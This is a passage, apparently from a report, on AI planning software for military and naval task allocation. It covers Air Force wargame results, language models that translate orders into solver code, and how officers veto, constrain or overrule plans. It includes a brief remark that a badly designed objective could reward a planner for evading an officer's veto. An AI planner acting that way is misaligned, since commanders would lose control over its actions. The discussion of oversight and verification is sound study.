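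The order of the two runs favoured the tools, because everyone had already practised on one scenario before using them. Some of the gain probably comes from that practice, though practice alone is unlikely to have made anyone seven times faster. Giving half the crews the tools first would have separated the two effects. The figures also come from what officials called an "initial analysis", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

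Even at the same error rate as people, software that produces three times as many answers also produces three times as many mistakes for somebody to find.

### DASH-2: sixteen-fold or 400-fold?

In July 2025, six companies and a military team wrote software that ranked the weapon systems available for use against a given target. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team running the series, told reporters that staff using traditional methods made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software made ten in about eight seconds.

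Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported a 400-fold difference in average time per plan. The staff made three plans in 16 minutes, or one every 320 seconds. The software made ten in eight seconds, or one every 0.8 seconds, so it finished 120 times sooner and with more plans.

Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led Cannon's team, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), saying that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. He doesn't say there what the Air Force timed. He may have been averaging over all seven teams, or counting time that people spent with the output, while Claude may have been describing one quick run. The human baseline is also uncertain, since one battle manager put the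 unaided process at about ten minutes.

Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager couldn't read 300 options for one decision and would work from the top of the software's ranking, so the quality of the first few options matters far more than the total. Ohlund gave no separate figure for those top options.

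Claude also told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The equivalent in a rescue would be sending a helicopter with an infrared camera to search in thick fog. An officer has to consider the camera and the forecast together to catch this mistake, which is easy to miss because the helicopter is available and has fuel, and infrared is usually a good way to find people in cold water.

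The official account of the same experiment, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". This doesn't contradict Claude, because people also make plans that don't work. But neither account gives the human error rate, so readers can't tell how accurate "on par" is. The only related figure is for one company, whose recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time. A single change to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. If people did about as well as that company, roughly three in ten of their plans were also invalid.

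Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the experiments, said some of the software's answers were wrong because the Air Force had not supplied any variables for weather, which a person would have considered automatically (DefenseScoop, *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, 2025). The War Zone called the errors hallucinations, which is probably the wrong word, because a hallucination is something that a model makes up. This kind of fault is easy to fix once someone notices it, but it is hard to know what other information the software lacks.

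Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and said a real system would take longer. Two weeks of work in 2025 is also a poor guide to what software can do now. A current language model would probably request weather information without prompting, though it would still need a forecast.

An AI planner that lists every available asset can suggest options that a specialist would never have considered, a benefit of the tools that the speed figures don't measure. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when something needs investigating, he immediately thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without putting the aircraft in harm's way. He said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment.

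### DASH-3: 97 percent against 48 percent

The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the strongest claim for the software. Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with tools from six companies and one military team to produce complete courses of action. The problems included moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea.

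Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 percent of these were viable and tactically valid. The software could generate them in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's courses of action were viable and valid.

Ohlund described the software as "up to 90% faster". If that means 90 percent less time, 19 minutes becomes 1.9 minutes, a tenfold gain. Cutting 19 minutes to less than one is more than a nineteenfold gain, so the two figures presumably measure different things. Neither figure is evidence that the software had slowed since the 400-fold result in the summer, because a full course of action takes more work than a ranked list, and Ohlund was quoting time saved, while the 400 came from counting plans per second.

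The gap in quality is between the best tool, which scored 97 percent, and people in general, who scored 48 percent. The Air Force did not publish the scores of the other tools or of the best human crew. Picking a winner after the event also inflates its score. If seven equally good tools each made 30 plans, and every plan had an 85 percent chance of being valid, the luckiest tool would score about 93 percent on average. Luck of that size can't explain a gap of 49 points, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to do somewhat worse next time.

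The winning tool also needed a lot of human help. People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages on the commander's intent and the performance of various equipment. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* reports that people under pressure often forgot or misremembered parts of it. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. But the company behind the 97 percent tool had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages so that its software could process them. The score therefore reflects both the software and this preparation, which the time of under a minute presumably excludes.

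In a real operation the information changes daily, so somebody would have to keep preparing it. The Air Force seems to know this. In *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors* (Host, 2026), Ohlund says the service wants companies to help it use AI to tag and categorise its data.

The human planners were working outside their specialism. The Air Force deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, gave the participants an hour, and kept them under stress. Most had trained for air operations but had to plan for several services at once. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to work without the classified networks and performance data they normally use. Certifying new software for those networks might have taken months, so the experiment used unclassified approximations.

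An experienced staff doing its usual job would almost certainly beat 48 percent, though nobody can say by how much. But it was fair to test people on unfamiliar problems, since the problems were new to the software too. An officer who has to divide work among a frigate, several makes of uncrewed boat and another service's aircraft will also often face problems they haven't trained for, which is when they most need help.

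The experiment was easier for the software in one way because the simulation couldn't fully represent weather, which had caused errors in the earlier experiments. The organisers instead announced weather effects manually, such as the closure of an airfield. A tool could therefore score 97 percent without showing that it would choose a sensor suited to the forecast. Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations, but a tool can omit information without hallucinating.

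Viability is also an easy standard for a planner to meet. In the earlier example of three vessels and three tasks, all six plans obey the constraints and so would count as viable, but their values range from 12 to 20 points. If the staff usually found the 20-point plan when they found one at all, and the software produced a stream of 14-point plans, the software would still score higher on viability. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part and had been sceptical at first, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but a good foundation. This is only an impression, but it suggests that a viable plan could still need a fair amount of work.

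DASH-3 gives good reason to think that well-prepared software can produce workable plans faster and more reliably than people who are new to a problem, but it provides little evidence about whether those plans are better than an expert's. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners. Generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

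### The 2026 experiments

When each step depends on the one before, errors can build up. If each step is right 97 percent of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them along the way, 91 percent of results are correct after three steps and only 67 percent after 13. Real steps are not independent, and a later one may expose an earlier mistake, but high scores on single steps don't guarantee a high score for the whole process.

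In May 2026 the Air Force linked three planning steps in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended possible actions, a second matched assets to them, and a third added the supporting assets needed for a full course of action. Six companies and a military team again supplied the software. Each simulation used tools from different companies, linked by software from the Air Force Research Laboratory. Members of the Space Force worked alongside the battle managers for the first time.

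The only performance figure made public is one captain's recollection. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they got "five or six taskings done" in that time. His team had practised for a week by then. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that the developers also improved the tools during that week, and that the laboratory's lead for the experiment saw a marked rise in the volume and quality of the plans submitted in the second week, though she gave no numbers. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the analysis was unfinished and that early trends resembled the previous results. There is no viability score for MASH, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell whether errors built up from one tool to the next.

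Another DASH followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. It asked teams to build modular tools that recommend actions and generate courses of action quickly, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during an operation. Ohlund said the Air Force was moving to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, in which people must weigh trade-offs. Such problems are more realistic, but plans for them are harder to score because experts may disagree about which ones are good.

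The laboratory measured each trial as it happened, with and without the companies' tools, and immediately showed the results to operators and developers. Henley's official account, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, contains none of those measurements. Like Edwards's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (2026), it focuses on cooperation between the services and a quicker way of buying software. The Air Force may have good reasons to keep the measurements private, but without them the best public evidence on plan quality dates from September 2025, while Ohlund told Host that the service plans to move from prototypes to development and deployment in 2027.

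### How often did people catch a bad plan?

Claude expects a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future", and Ohlund says people will still make the final decisions. The value of that safeguard depends on how often people reject bad plans and keep good ones. None of the published results includes either rate.

Catching errors can matter as much as avoiding them. If a tool is right 97 percent of the time and its crew accepts every plan, three bad plans in every hundred get through. The same number get through if the tool is right 70 percent of the time and its crew catches nine in ten of the bad plans. The Air Force has reported how accurate the tools are but not how well crews can check them.

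DASH-3 gives some reason to doubt that the crews would have spotted a faulty plan, since about half of their own plans failed. Checking a plan is usually easier than making one, so they may have been much better at checking than this failure rate suggests. But someone who doesn't know what a piece of equipment can do will have trouble noticing that a plan misuses it. Henley reported growing trust in the tools as a success of the experiment. Trust is useful if the tool deserves it, but it also makes people less likely to look for mistakes. This problem is related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong.

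Checking also takes time, which the most striking speed figures leave out. If an officer spent two minutes reading each of the ten plans produced in eight seconds, the reading would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff in DASH-2 needed to make three plans of their own. The figures that clearly include people's work are much smaller, with a sevenfold gain in DASH-1 and five or six taskings in the time of one in MASH. Those are more realistic guides to what a staff would gain, but even they don't measure how much checking people did, and crews would have recorded faster times by approving every plan unread.

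The Air Force could measure this without much extra work. The organisers could slip plans with known faults, such as too little fuel for an aircraft to get home, into the software's output and count how many the crews rejected, how long they took, and how many sound plans they also rejected. Operators in MASH already had orders to stress-test the software's logic, and by July the laboratory had software that recorded each trial.

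## Why might a narrow optimiser suit the work, and where does it fail?

A narrow optimiser is a program that only searches for the best-scoring plan for one defined problem. Examples include the integer programs and auctions that divide work among a frigate and two boats. Language models can now write plans too, and they contain a great deal of knowledge about fog, fuel and fishing boats that no solver has. A navy might reasonably ask why it would still want a planner that works from a table of numbers.

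### The case for a narrow planner

A narrow optimiser suits the work largely because finding the best plan is pure calculation once the staff have listed the vessels, the tasks, the value of each pairing and the rules. General knowledge adds nothing to that calculation. The plan is also easy to check against the rules. A short program can go through it vessel by vessel and confirm that none has two tasks at once and that each has enough fuel, without any information about how the optimiser found the plan.

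Engineers can also rely on tests of a narrow planner, because a solver given the same table and enough time to finish returns the same best score every time. They can reproduce a fault, fix it and confirm that it has gone. If the solver has to stop after two minutes, though, a slower computer may give a worse plan. Language models are less consistent. Tuzov and colleagues gave each model 44 test commands, five times each. The smallest model produced an acceptable plan at least once for 93.2 percent of the commands, but only 70.0 percent of its attempts succeeded, so on many commands it succeeded on one try and failed on another. The best model succeeded at least once on every command and on 93.2 percent of attempts.

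A narrow planner also optimises only its score. If an officer forbids a plan, the solver searches for the best remaining one. An ordinary allocation score does not reward evading an officer's veto, although a badly designed one could.

Clare, Cummings and colleagues argue in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that automated planners can be faster and more accurate than people at planning routes and allocating tasks when there are many variables and little time. But they also call these planners "brittle", because the planners account only for the quantities their designers thought of in advance.

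Some American defence officials want something similar, but their reason is concern about generative AI in weapons. They told Bloomberg that the military should use generative AI only to translate commands, not to control how drones behave, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Their concern doesn't establish which kind of program allocates search areas better.

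### The case for a general model

The officials don't speak for the whole Pentagon. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to deploy AI agents broadly across the battlefield, as The Decoder also reports. Companies have an obvious interest in agreeing. Scout AI sells an orchestrator called Fury, which it contrasts in a press release with systems that depend on "hand-engineered code and conditional logic". Fury reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in that vehicle's format. If it works as advertised, a fleet could add a new make of boat without waiting for programmers.

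The case for a narrow optimiser can no longer easily rest on the claim that language models can't plan, as it might have a few years ago. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new planning tasks in eight domains, written in the formal language that planning software uses, and gave them to language models without any tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three conventional planners solved 234 with half an hour per task. GPT-3.5 solved none, which shows how quickly language models have improved. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231, so it was not relying heavily on familiar words.

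The language models did especially well on tasks with repetitive patterns, but Gemini trailed the best conventional planner in two domains that matter for fleets. In the domains that Corrêa and colleagues give as examples of logistics and resource management, Gemini solved 16 and 30 of 45 tasks respectively, while the planner solved 34 and 33. Any valid plan counted as a success, however inefficient. Corrêa and colleagues say that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the best plan, and they did not test problems with timing or numerical quantities, which are common in fleet planning. Newer models may well do better on all of this.

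Some of the advantages of a narrow optimiser remain if a navy switches to a general model. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validation program and discarded the ones that failed. A navy could do the same, and the rules would be just as checkable. It could also use the solver's upper limit. In the earlier fuel example, solving the relaxed problem showed that no plan could score above 19.75, and that limit applies whether a language model or an officer wrote the plan.

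The remaining difference is in how much computing power each approach needs. In the comparison, the conventional planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while the language models needed clusters of graphics processors and far more energy. A ship with a satellite link can use such a cluster ashore, but one that loses the link has to carry its own hardware or use a smaller model.

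### Fog, and what the score leaves out

Suppose fog settles over the area where the yacht went missing, reducing the value of the frigate's search from 8 points to 6, and nobody updates the planner. It still recommends sending the frigate to search, boat A to escort and boat B to watch the strait, and scores this plan at 20 points. The plan is now worth 18, less than the 19 points for the plan it rejected, in which the frigate escorts, B searches and A watches.

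When an officer looks out of the window and sends the frigate back to the escort, the actual result improves by one point, but the planner's score falls from 20 to 19. A review that judged officers by the planner's score would record this good decision as a bad one.

The officer can get this wrong too. If the fog hampers boat B as badly as the frigate, the value of B's search falls from 6 to 4. The escort plan is then worth 17, and the planner's original choice, at 18, is still the best available. Somebody has to notice the fog, judge which vessel it harms most, and then compare whole plans. The planner does the comparison very well once the staff have entered the new values.

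That assumes the planner can take them as inputs. The DASH-2 software that ignored cloud had no weather data. Clare and colleagues describe the same problem with a scheduler for Air Force satellites. Its designers found it hard to write a person's complete objective function in advance, partly because the algorithm never receives all the information that the person has.

More computing power doesn't fix this and can make it worse. Suppose six plans are each truly worth 18 points, and the table overrates or underrates each one by 2 points with equal chance. If the errors are independent, at least one plan is overrated 63 times out of 64, so a planner that picks the highest score will nearly always choose a plan scored at 20 points that delivers 18. Real plans share pairings, so their errors overlap and the effect is smaller, but the top plan often ranks first partly because somebody overvalued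 it.

A general model with access to the forecast might have detected the fog unprompted, which is the best argument for including one somewhere in the system. It would still have to estimate how much the fog matters for each vessel, and that estimate might be poor.

### Letting operators change the objective

If the score can be wrong, an obvious remedy is to let people change it during the mission. Clare and colleagues tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in a study published in 2012. One operator supervised four simulated uncrewed vehicles, including a boat and an armed aircraft, as they searched land and sea for moving contacts and followed the ones they found. The operator identified each contact, and the vehicles divided the tasks among themselves with the bundle algorithm. Operators could create tasks and accept, reject or modify a proposed schedule, but they couldn't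 give a task to a particular vehicle. An alert sounded whenever the planner found a schedule at least 5 percent better than the current one.

The adjustable objective had five goals: covering new area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking contacts, attacking hostile ones and saving fuel. Selecting a goal gave it a weight of 1, and deselecting it reduced the weight to 0.05. Deselecting the attack goal reduced its weight to 0, so that the planner would never schedule an attack unless the operator had asked for one.

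Thirty people took part, in three groups. One group had a fixed objective, another could select one goal at a time, and the third could select any combination of goals. Each person flew two 20-minute missions. In one mission the orders stayed the same, and in the other they changed every five minutes, for example from searching widely to keeping close track of every contact.

The three groups did not differ significantly on the main measures, such as the area searched and the number of contacts found. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, so this result is weak evidence that there is no benefit.

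The group that chose one goal at a time found more contacts in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put searching first. It also made the only serious mistakes, when three of its members destroyed a target in the first ten minutes, while their orders forbade it. Random assignment of the thirty operators would put all three in the same group about 9 percent of the time, so the pattern is suggestive but could be luck. The single-goal group changed the objective 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 times in the group that could combine goals. Clare and colleagues think the extra switching probably caused the errors, though they can't rule out poor training or a poor interface.

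The planner seems to have followed these operators' instructions. It scheduled attacks only when they had selected that goal, and each launch needed their approval. Letting people correct a planner's goals also creates a risk that they will enter the wrong ones.

The people who could combine goals answered questions about the situation more accurately than the other groups and, in the changing mission, replied faster to some messages than people with the fixed objective. They also rated their own performance and confidence highest, although their missions went no better. They were no happier with the plans, and one wrote of the planner, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things".

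There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21, who learned the system in about 45 minutes. Only one had served in the military, although an earlier experiment with the same system found that military experience made no difference. The simulated sensors never missed anything. People found 11 percent more contacts when their orders kept changing, but each new order also reminded them of their task, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. In the thesis on the same experiment, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) concludes only that adjustable objectives "could be beneficial".

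In an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, summarised by Clare and colleagues, six people planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft before take-off, with instructions to maximise the value of the targets covered and minimise time. By those two measures, the best plans came from the version of the planning software that did not let people change the objective. Participants said afterwards that they had also considered risk and other factors. The plans they made when they could change the objective may therefore have been worse, or may have been better by a standard the experiment didn't score, and a sample of six is too small to tell which. Participants gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control.

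Adjustable weights wouldn't have helped much in the fog, because a weight changes a task's value for every vessel, and the fog changed it for only one. Suppose the officer, worried about the yacht, doubles the weight on searching. The planner, which still has the old values, scores the frigate's search plan at 28 and the escort plan at 25, so the wrong plan's lead grows from 1 point to 3.

### Orders in plain language

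Officers don't naturally think in terms of the numerical weights an optimiser uses. Clare and colleagues cite research by Hanson and others which found that people planning routes for several uncrewed aircraft thought about overall goals and seldom about numerical optimisation. The newer designs therefore put a general language model between the officer and the narrow solver to handle the language, while the solver does the arithmetic.

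In another test of FLEET, Rivera and colleagues kept the language model's ratings of each robot but replaced the solver with an auction. The success rate fell from 59 to 50 percent overall. It stayed at 56 percent on jobs whose steps could happen in any order, but fell from 53 to 44 percent where the order mattered and from 67 to 50 percent where the robots had different abilities. The solver therefore helped most when the robots had different abilities, as is usual in a mixed fleet.

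The US military is now paying to find out whether companies can build this for real fleets. On 13 January 2026 it launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, with prizes of up to $100 million. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) describes software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for machines. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Companies compete in a series of sprints and drop out if they fail one.

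Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the warfare group, wants people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". These are close to the parts of an optimisation problem, with effects as tasks, priorities as values and timing as another constraint. But the launch announcement doesn't specify whether a solver or a language model should allocate tasks, and the competitors' approaches seem to differ. OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working together on the entire project. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew in February after an internal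 ethics review.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* quotes some of the sample orders in the guidance to companies. One tells the craft to hold position, conserve battery and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". A sailor would understand this at once, but a solver needs a definition of a threat, the coordinates of the line, and a rule for a boat that can't hold its position against the current without draining its battery. The guidance also requires the software to show operators realistically what the vehicles are doing and whether they can be reached, "preventing false assumptions of control".

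The contest covers uncrewed vehicles of different types and makes, which is only part of what a planner for crewed and uncrewed ships would need to handle. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* suggests that the outcome may be the real test of how well people and swarms understand each other. The contest was supposed to take six months but isn't over. On 19 November the Department of War said it would publish the results when the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

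### How an order goes wrong in translation

Suppose an officer says, "Get the merchant ship through, find the yacht, and keep a boat back if you can." The fleet can always keep a boat back by dropping a task, so the reserve must be given a value in points. If the language model turns it into a constraint, the solver might send the frigate to search and boat A to escort, and hold boat B in reserve. That plan scores 15 points and leaves the strait unwatched. If the language model treats the reserve as a preference worth less than 5 points, all three vessels work and the score is 20. The officer didn't mention the watch, perhaps because it is a standing duty that nobody bothers to repeat, or perhaps because the officer meant to drop it.

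In *Team Players*, an article on plain-language control of naval robots, Strachan warns that language models "tend to fill in gaps and make assumptions" in such cases. A more capable model would guess better, but some orders have more than one sensible meaning. *OptiLoop* (2026), which checks and repairs optimisation programs written by language models, lists ambiguous descriptions among the failures its checks still miss.

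Other mistakes are plain errors. *OptArgus* (2026) lists several, including maximising something that the request said to minimise, leaving out a constraint, and replacing a shared limit with separate ones. The last could happen in the fuel example, where the tanker had three loads for the whole group, and the frigate's search and A's escort each needed two. The best plan within that limit scored 19. If the language model instead allots one load to each vessel, it wrongly rules out both the frigate's search and A's escort, but the solver still returns the same 19-point plan because that plan uses neither.

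Anyone who checked only the answer would conclude that the translation was right. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) warns of this kind of accident. The mistake shows when the frigate breaks down. The correct model then sends A to escort and B to search, for 13 points. The faulty model can't use A as an escort, so its plan scores only 10. That plan breaks no rule, so a constraint check would pass it. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested language models that write problems for solvers and also found that an unnecessary constraint often leads to a valid plan that is worse than the best one.

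These silent errors are common. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write solver code for a set of industrial problems. Code that ran but misstated the problem was more common than code that failed. Three rounds of self-correction repaired 66.7 percent of the failures but only 21.4 percent of the misstatements, since running the code doesn't reveal them. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, reports an extreme case in which DeepSeek-V3.2's formulations could be solved 91.1 percent of the time but were correct only 0.5 percent of the time. Those problems combined several parts and were meant to be hard, and Zhou and colleagues' main experiments used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and now old model. A current model would surely do better than either. But the gap between how often the code runs and how often it states the problem correctly is still the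 one to measure, because a polished demonstration won't reveal it.

### Checks and read-back

Staff can protect the most important standing rules, such as the helicopter's fuel reserve or the limit on a crew's working hours, by writing them once by hand instead of having the language model translate them. A separate program then checks every plan against these rules. This check prevents the helicopter from being sent out with too little fuel even if the language model misreads an order, but a misread order can still send it to the wrong place.

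To find errors in the translation itself, testers can change a number and see whether the answer changes. In the fuel example, if they raise the tanker's supply from three loads to four, the correct model's best score rises from 19 to 20. A model that left out the fuel limit scores 20 both times, and the one that shares the loads equally stays at 19 because each vessel still gets less than two. Raising the supply to six loads would hide the equal-shares fault, because each vessel would get two and that model would also reach 20.

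The survey describes ReLoop, which applies this idea automatically, mainly to detect missing constraints. On hard problems, it raised the share of correct translations by Claude Opus from 22.6 to 31.1 percent, which still leaves most of them wrong. *VeriSimpl* (2026) uses the solver to generate simplified questions that a language model can reason about more easily. For the frigate and boats, one such question might be which task the frigate should take if it were the only vessel left. The answer is plainly the escort, so a translation that gives any other answer has a fault.

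None of these tests can show what the officer meant, so the program has to check with the officer, much as a radio operator repeats an order before acting on it. A read-back for the order about the yacht might be: "The frigate will search. Boat A will escort the merchant ship. Boat B will stay free. No vessel will watch the strait." An officer is most likely to object to the last sentence, which a program that listed only the assignments would omit. It would also help to say that keeping B free loses 5 points.

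*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans* supports this from experience. Tuzov and colleagues recommend that a system report separately which robots the order named, which ones the plan includes, which it skipped and which have arrived. In one session, their operator asked for a column, with the robots one behind another, and the system planned it correctly. When the operator asked for a column again, the system lined the robots up side by side. The second plan passed the format check, and the robots assembled in the wrong shape. Reading back the word "column" would not have revealed the error, so the program would have had to describe or draw the planned positions.

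The read-back should therefore start from what the solver returned. A language model often writes the problem in mathematics and then turns that into code, and it can make new mistakes in the second step. *ORSMT* (2026) compared the two versions in 951 cases where its checker could decide every constraint. In 546 of them, the code added a restriction that the mathematical version didn't imply, and in 415 it dropped one; some cases had both errors. Those cases were a small part of more than 18,000 outputs, so the rates may not hold generally. Still, an officer who approved an accurate summary of the mathematical version could easily have approved something the solver never received.

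*Opt-Verifier* (2026) automates the right kind of read-back. One language model describes the solver's solution in words, and another checks the description for logical or mathematical errors. This could catch many mistakes before they reach an officer, but both models may make the same wrong assumption about an order, and neither has access to what the officer left unsaid. An officer can hear the whole plan for three vessels in a few seconds, but for sixty the program would have to report only the surprising parts, and the staff would need to test whether it picks the right ones.

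## By what means can a person overrule a plan?

An officer who disagrees with a plan can do anything from rejecting all of it to steering one boat by hand. The choice matters because each method gives the planner different information about what was wrong. In the earlier example of the frigate and two boats, the best plan scores 20 points by having boat A escort the merchant ship, the frigate search for the yacht and boat B watch the strait.

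### Rejecting the whole plan

The broadest control is approval before execution, which keeps the commander in the loop. If the commander rejects a plan, the planner has to find another, and it needs a rule that keeps it from returning the same one. In an integer program, that rule is one more constraint:

x(A,escort) + x(frigate,search) + x(B,watch) ≤ 2

This allows at most two of the three rejected pairings to recur. The solver then returns the best of the other five plans, worth 19 points, in which the frigate escorts, boat B searches and boat A watches.

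Adding a constraint that excludes the rejected plan works for three vessels. In a fleet of sixty, it removes one plan from an enormous number, and the next best may differ only by swapping two small boats. A commander who disliked where the first plan put the frigate would probably find it in the same place again. A good interface would therefore let the commander mark the part they object to, rather than only reject the whole plan.

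Plans also go out of date before the commander approves them. If the commander takes twenty minutes to accept a plan, boat A may no longer be able to reach the merchant ship in time. The software should check the plan again when the commander approves it and warn them if it no longer works.

Rejecting a plan is more informative when the system offers alternatives. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a fighter cockpit designed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) for pilots who manage several uncrewed aircraft. When the planning system finds a problem with the current plan, it displays that plan beside the alternatives, and the pilot picks one or adapts it. Each plan has an estimated success rate, with separate bars for how well it meets the objectives and how much risk it carries. Icons underneath turn yellow or red to mark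 problems with, for example, timing or the danger to the pilot's own aircraft.

The two separate bars are the best part of the design because they let the pilot judge whether the gain is worth the danger to a crew. A single score can hide that danger in a weight that somebody chose weeks earlier. Fighter pilots helped develop the concept, but DLR has not yet evaluated it with them, so there is no evidence that pilots choose better plans this way.

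With a veto, the officer is on the loop and has a limited time to cancel a change before the planner carries it out. After a veto, the fleet normally continues with its current plan, so the software has to confirm that this plan still works.

The veto window must be long enough for the officer to notice the message, understand it and decide, and it must close before the change becomes hard to undo. Moving a patrol line a few miles usually allows enough time for this. Sending a helicopter too far out to return to its ship may not, and the planner should then wait for approval.

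Very short veto windows are probably worthless. In an experiment by Heilemann and colleagues, eight German Air Force pilots took about 20 seconds on average to find and correct a mistake in their plan, even though the planning software pointed out conflicts directly. Without the software, they took about 180 seconds. The figures are rough because the pilots made only five such mistakes altogether, but a ten-second veto window would leave little time for thought.

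### Adding a condition

Instead of rejecting a plan, the officer can change what every plan has to satisfy. This can happen before the mission or during it, and the planner solves the problem again with the new condition included. Strenzke (2019), in *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, lists five kinds of instruction that an earlier researcher, Christopher Miller, had proposed for uncrewed vehicles. At sea they might be:

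- a goal: "find the yacht";
- part of a plan: "the frigate escorts first, and you fill in the rest";
- a prohibition: "no boat enters the shallows";
- a requirement: "one boat stays within ten miles of the frigate";
- a policy: "time matters more than fuel".

Strenzke argues that all five are constraints with different settings. Each one requires or forbids an action or a situation, and may apply only at certain times. Each is either hard, so that every plan must meet it, or soft, so that a plan loses points for breaking it.

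Strenzke, at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, built a planner for the commander of a simulated transport helicopter who also directed three uncrewed aircraft scouting the route ahead. The planner treated preferences from the mission briefing, such as which corridor to fly through, as soft constraints. If the commander chose a corridor or a landing site during the flight, that choice became a hard constraint that the planner had to work within.

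The difference between hard and soft constraints matters most when someone is trying to overrule the planner. A soft constraint only changes a plan's score, so the planner can still choose a different plan. If the commander prefers to keep the frigate on escort duty and that preference is worth half a point, the 19-point escort plan rises to 19.5 and the planner still sends the frigate to search. An officer who intends a binding order has to enter it as a hard constraint.

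Hard constraints can rule out every plan. Suppose the rules require a search of the yacht, boat B has broken down, and boat A lacks the camera for searching. If the commander then requires the frigate to stay on escort duty, no plan meets all the conditions. The planner that Miller, Funk and colleagues describe in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (2002) either follows the person's instructions or reports why no plan can. Here, it would be useful to report that the rules require a search and only the frigate can do one.

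The Munich planner did worse, because its solver failed without an explanation when a human instruction broke one of the planner's rules. If the time limits alone made a plan impossible, the search never ended, so the software had to stop it after a set period. A pilot who sees no plan can't tell whether the instruction was impossible or the computer was too slow.

### Fixing one assignment

Often the officer's objection is specific. The commander wants the frigate with the merchant ship, perhaps because the ship's master has asked for a crewed escort, and sets x(frigate,escort) to 1. The software can respond in two ways:

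| Plan | Escort | Search | Watch | Total | Vessels reassigned | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boat A | Frigate | Boat B | 20 | none | none |
| Swap | Frigate | Boat A | Boat B | 17 | 2 | 3 |
| Solve again | Frigate | Boat B | Boat A | 19 | 3 | 1 |

The swap repairs the plan by having the frigate trade tasks with one other vessel, and leaves everything else alone. Solving again keeps the frigate on escort duty and finds the best use of the other two vessels, which means moving boat B as well.

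The commander's decision lowers the score by only 1 point, because any plan with the frigate on escort duty can score at most 19. The swap loses another 2 points by leaving boat B where it was. An officer who sees only "this override loses 3 points" might withdraw a sensible order when most of the loss comes from a poor repair of the plan. The screen should show both plans and the vessels each one moves.

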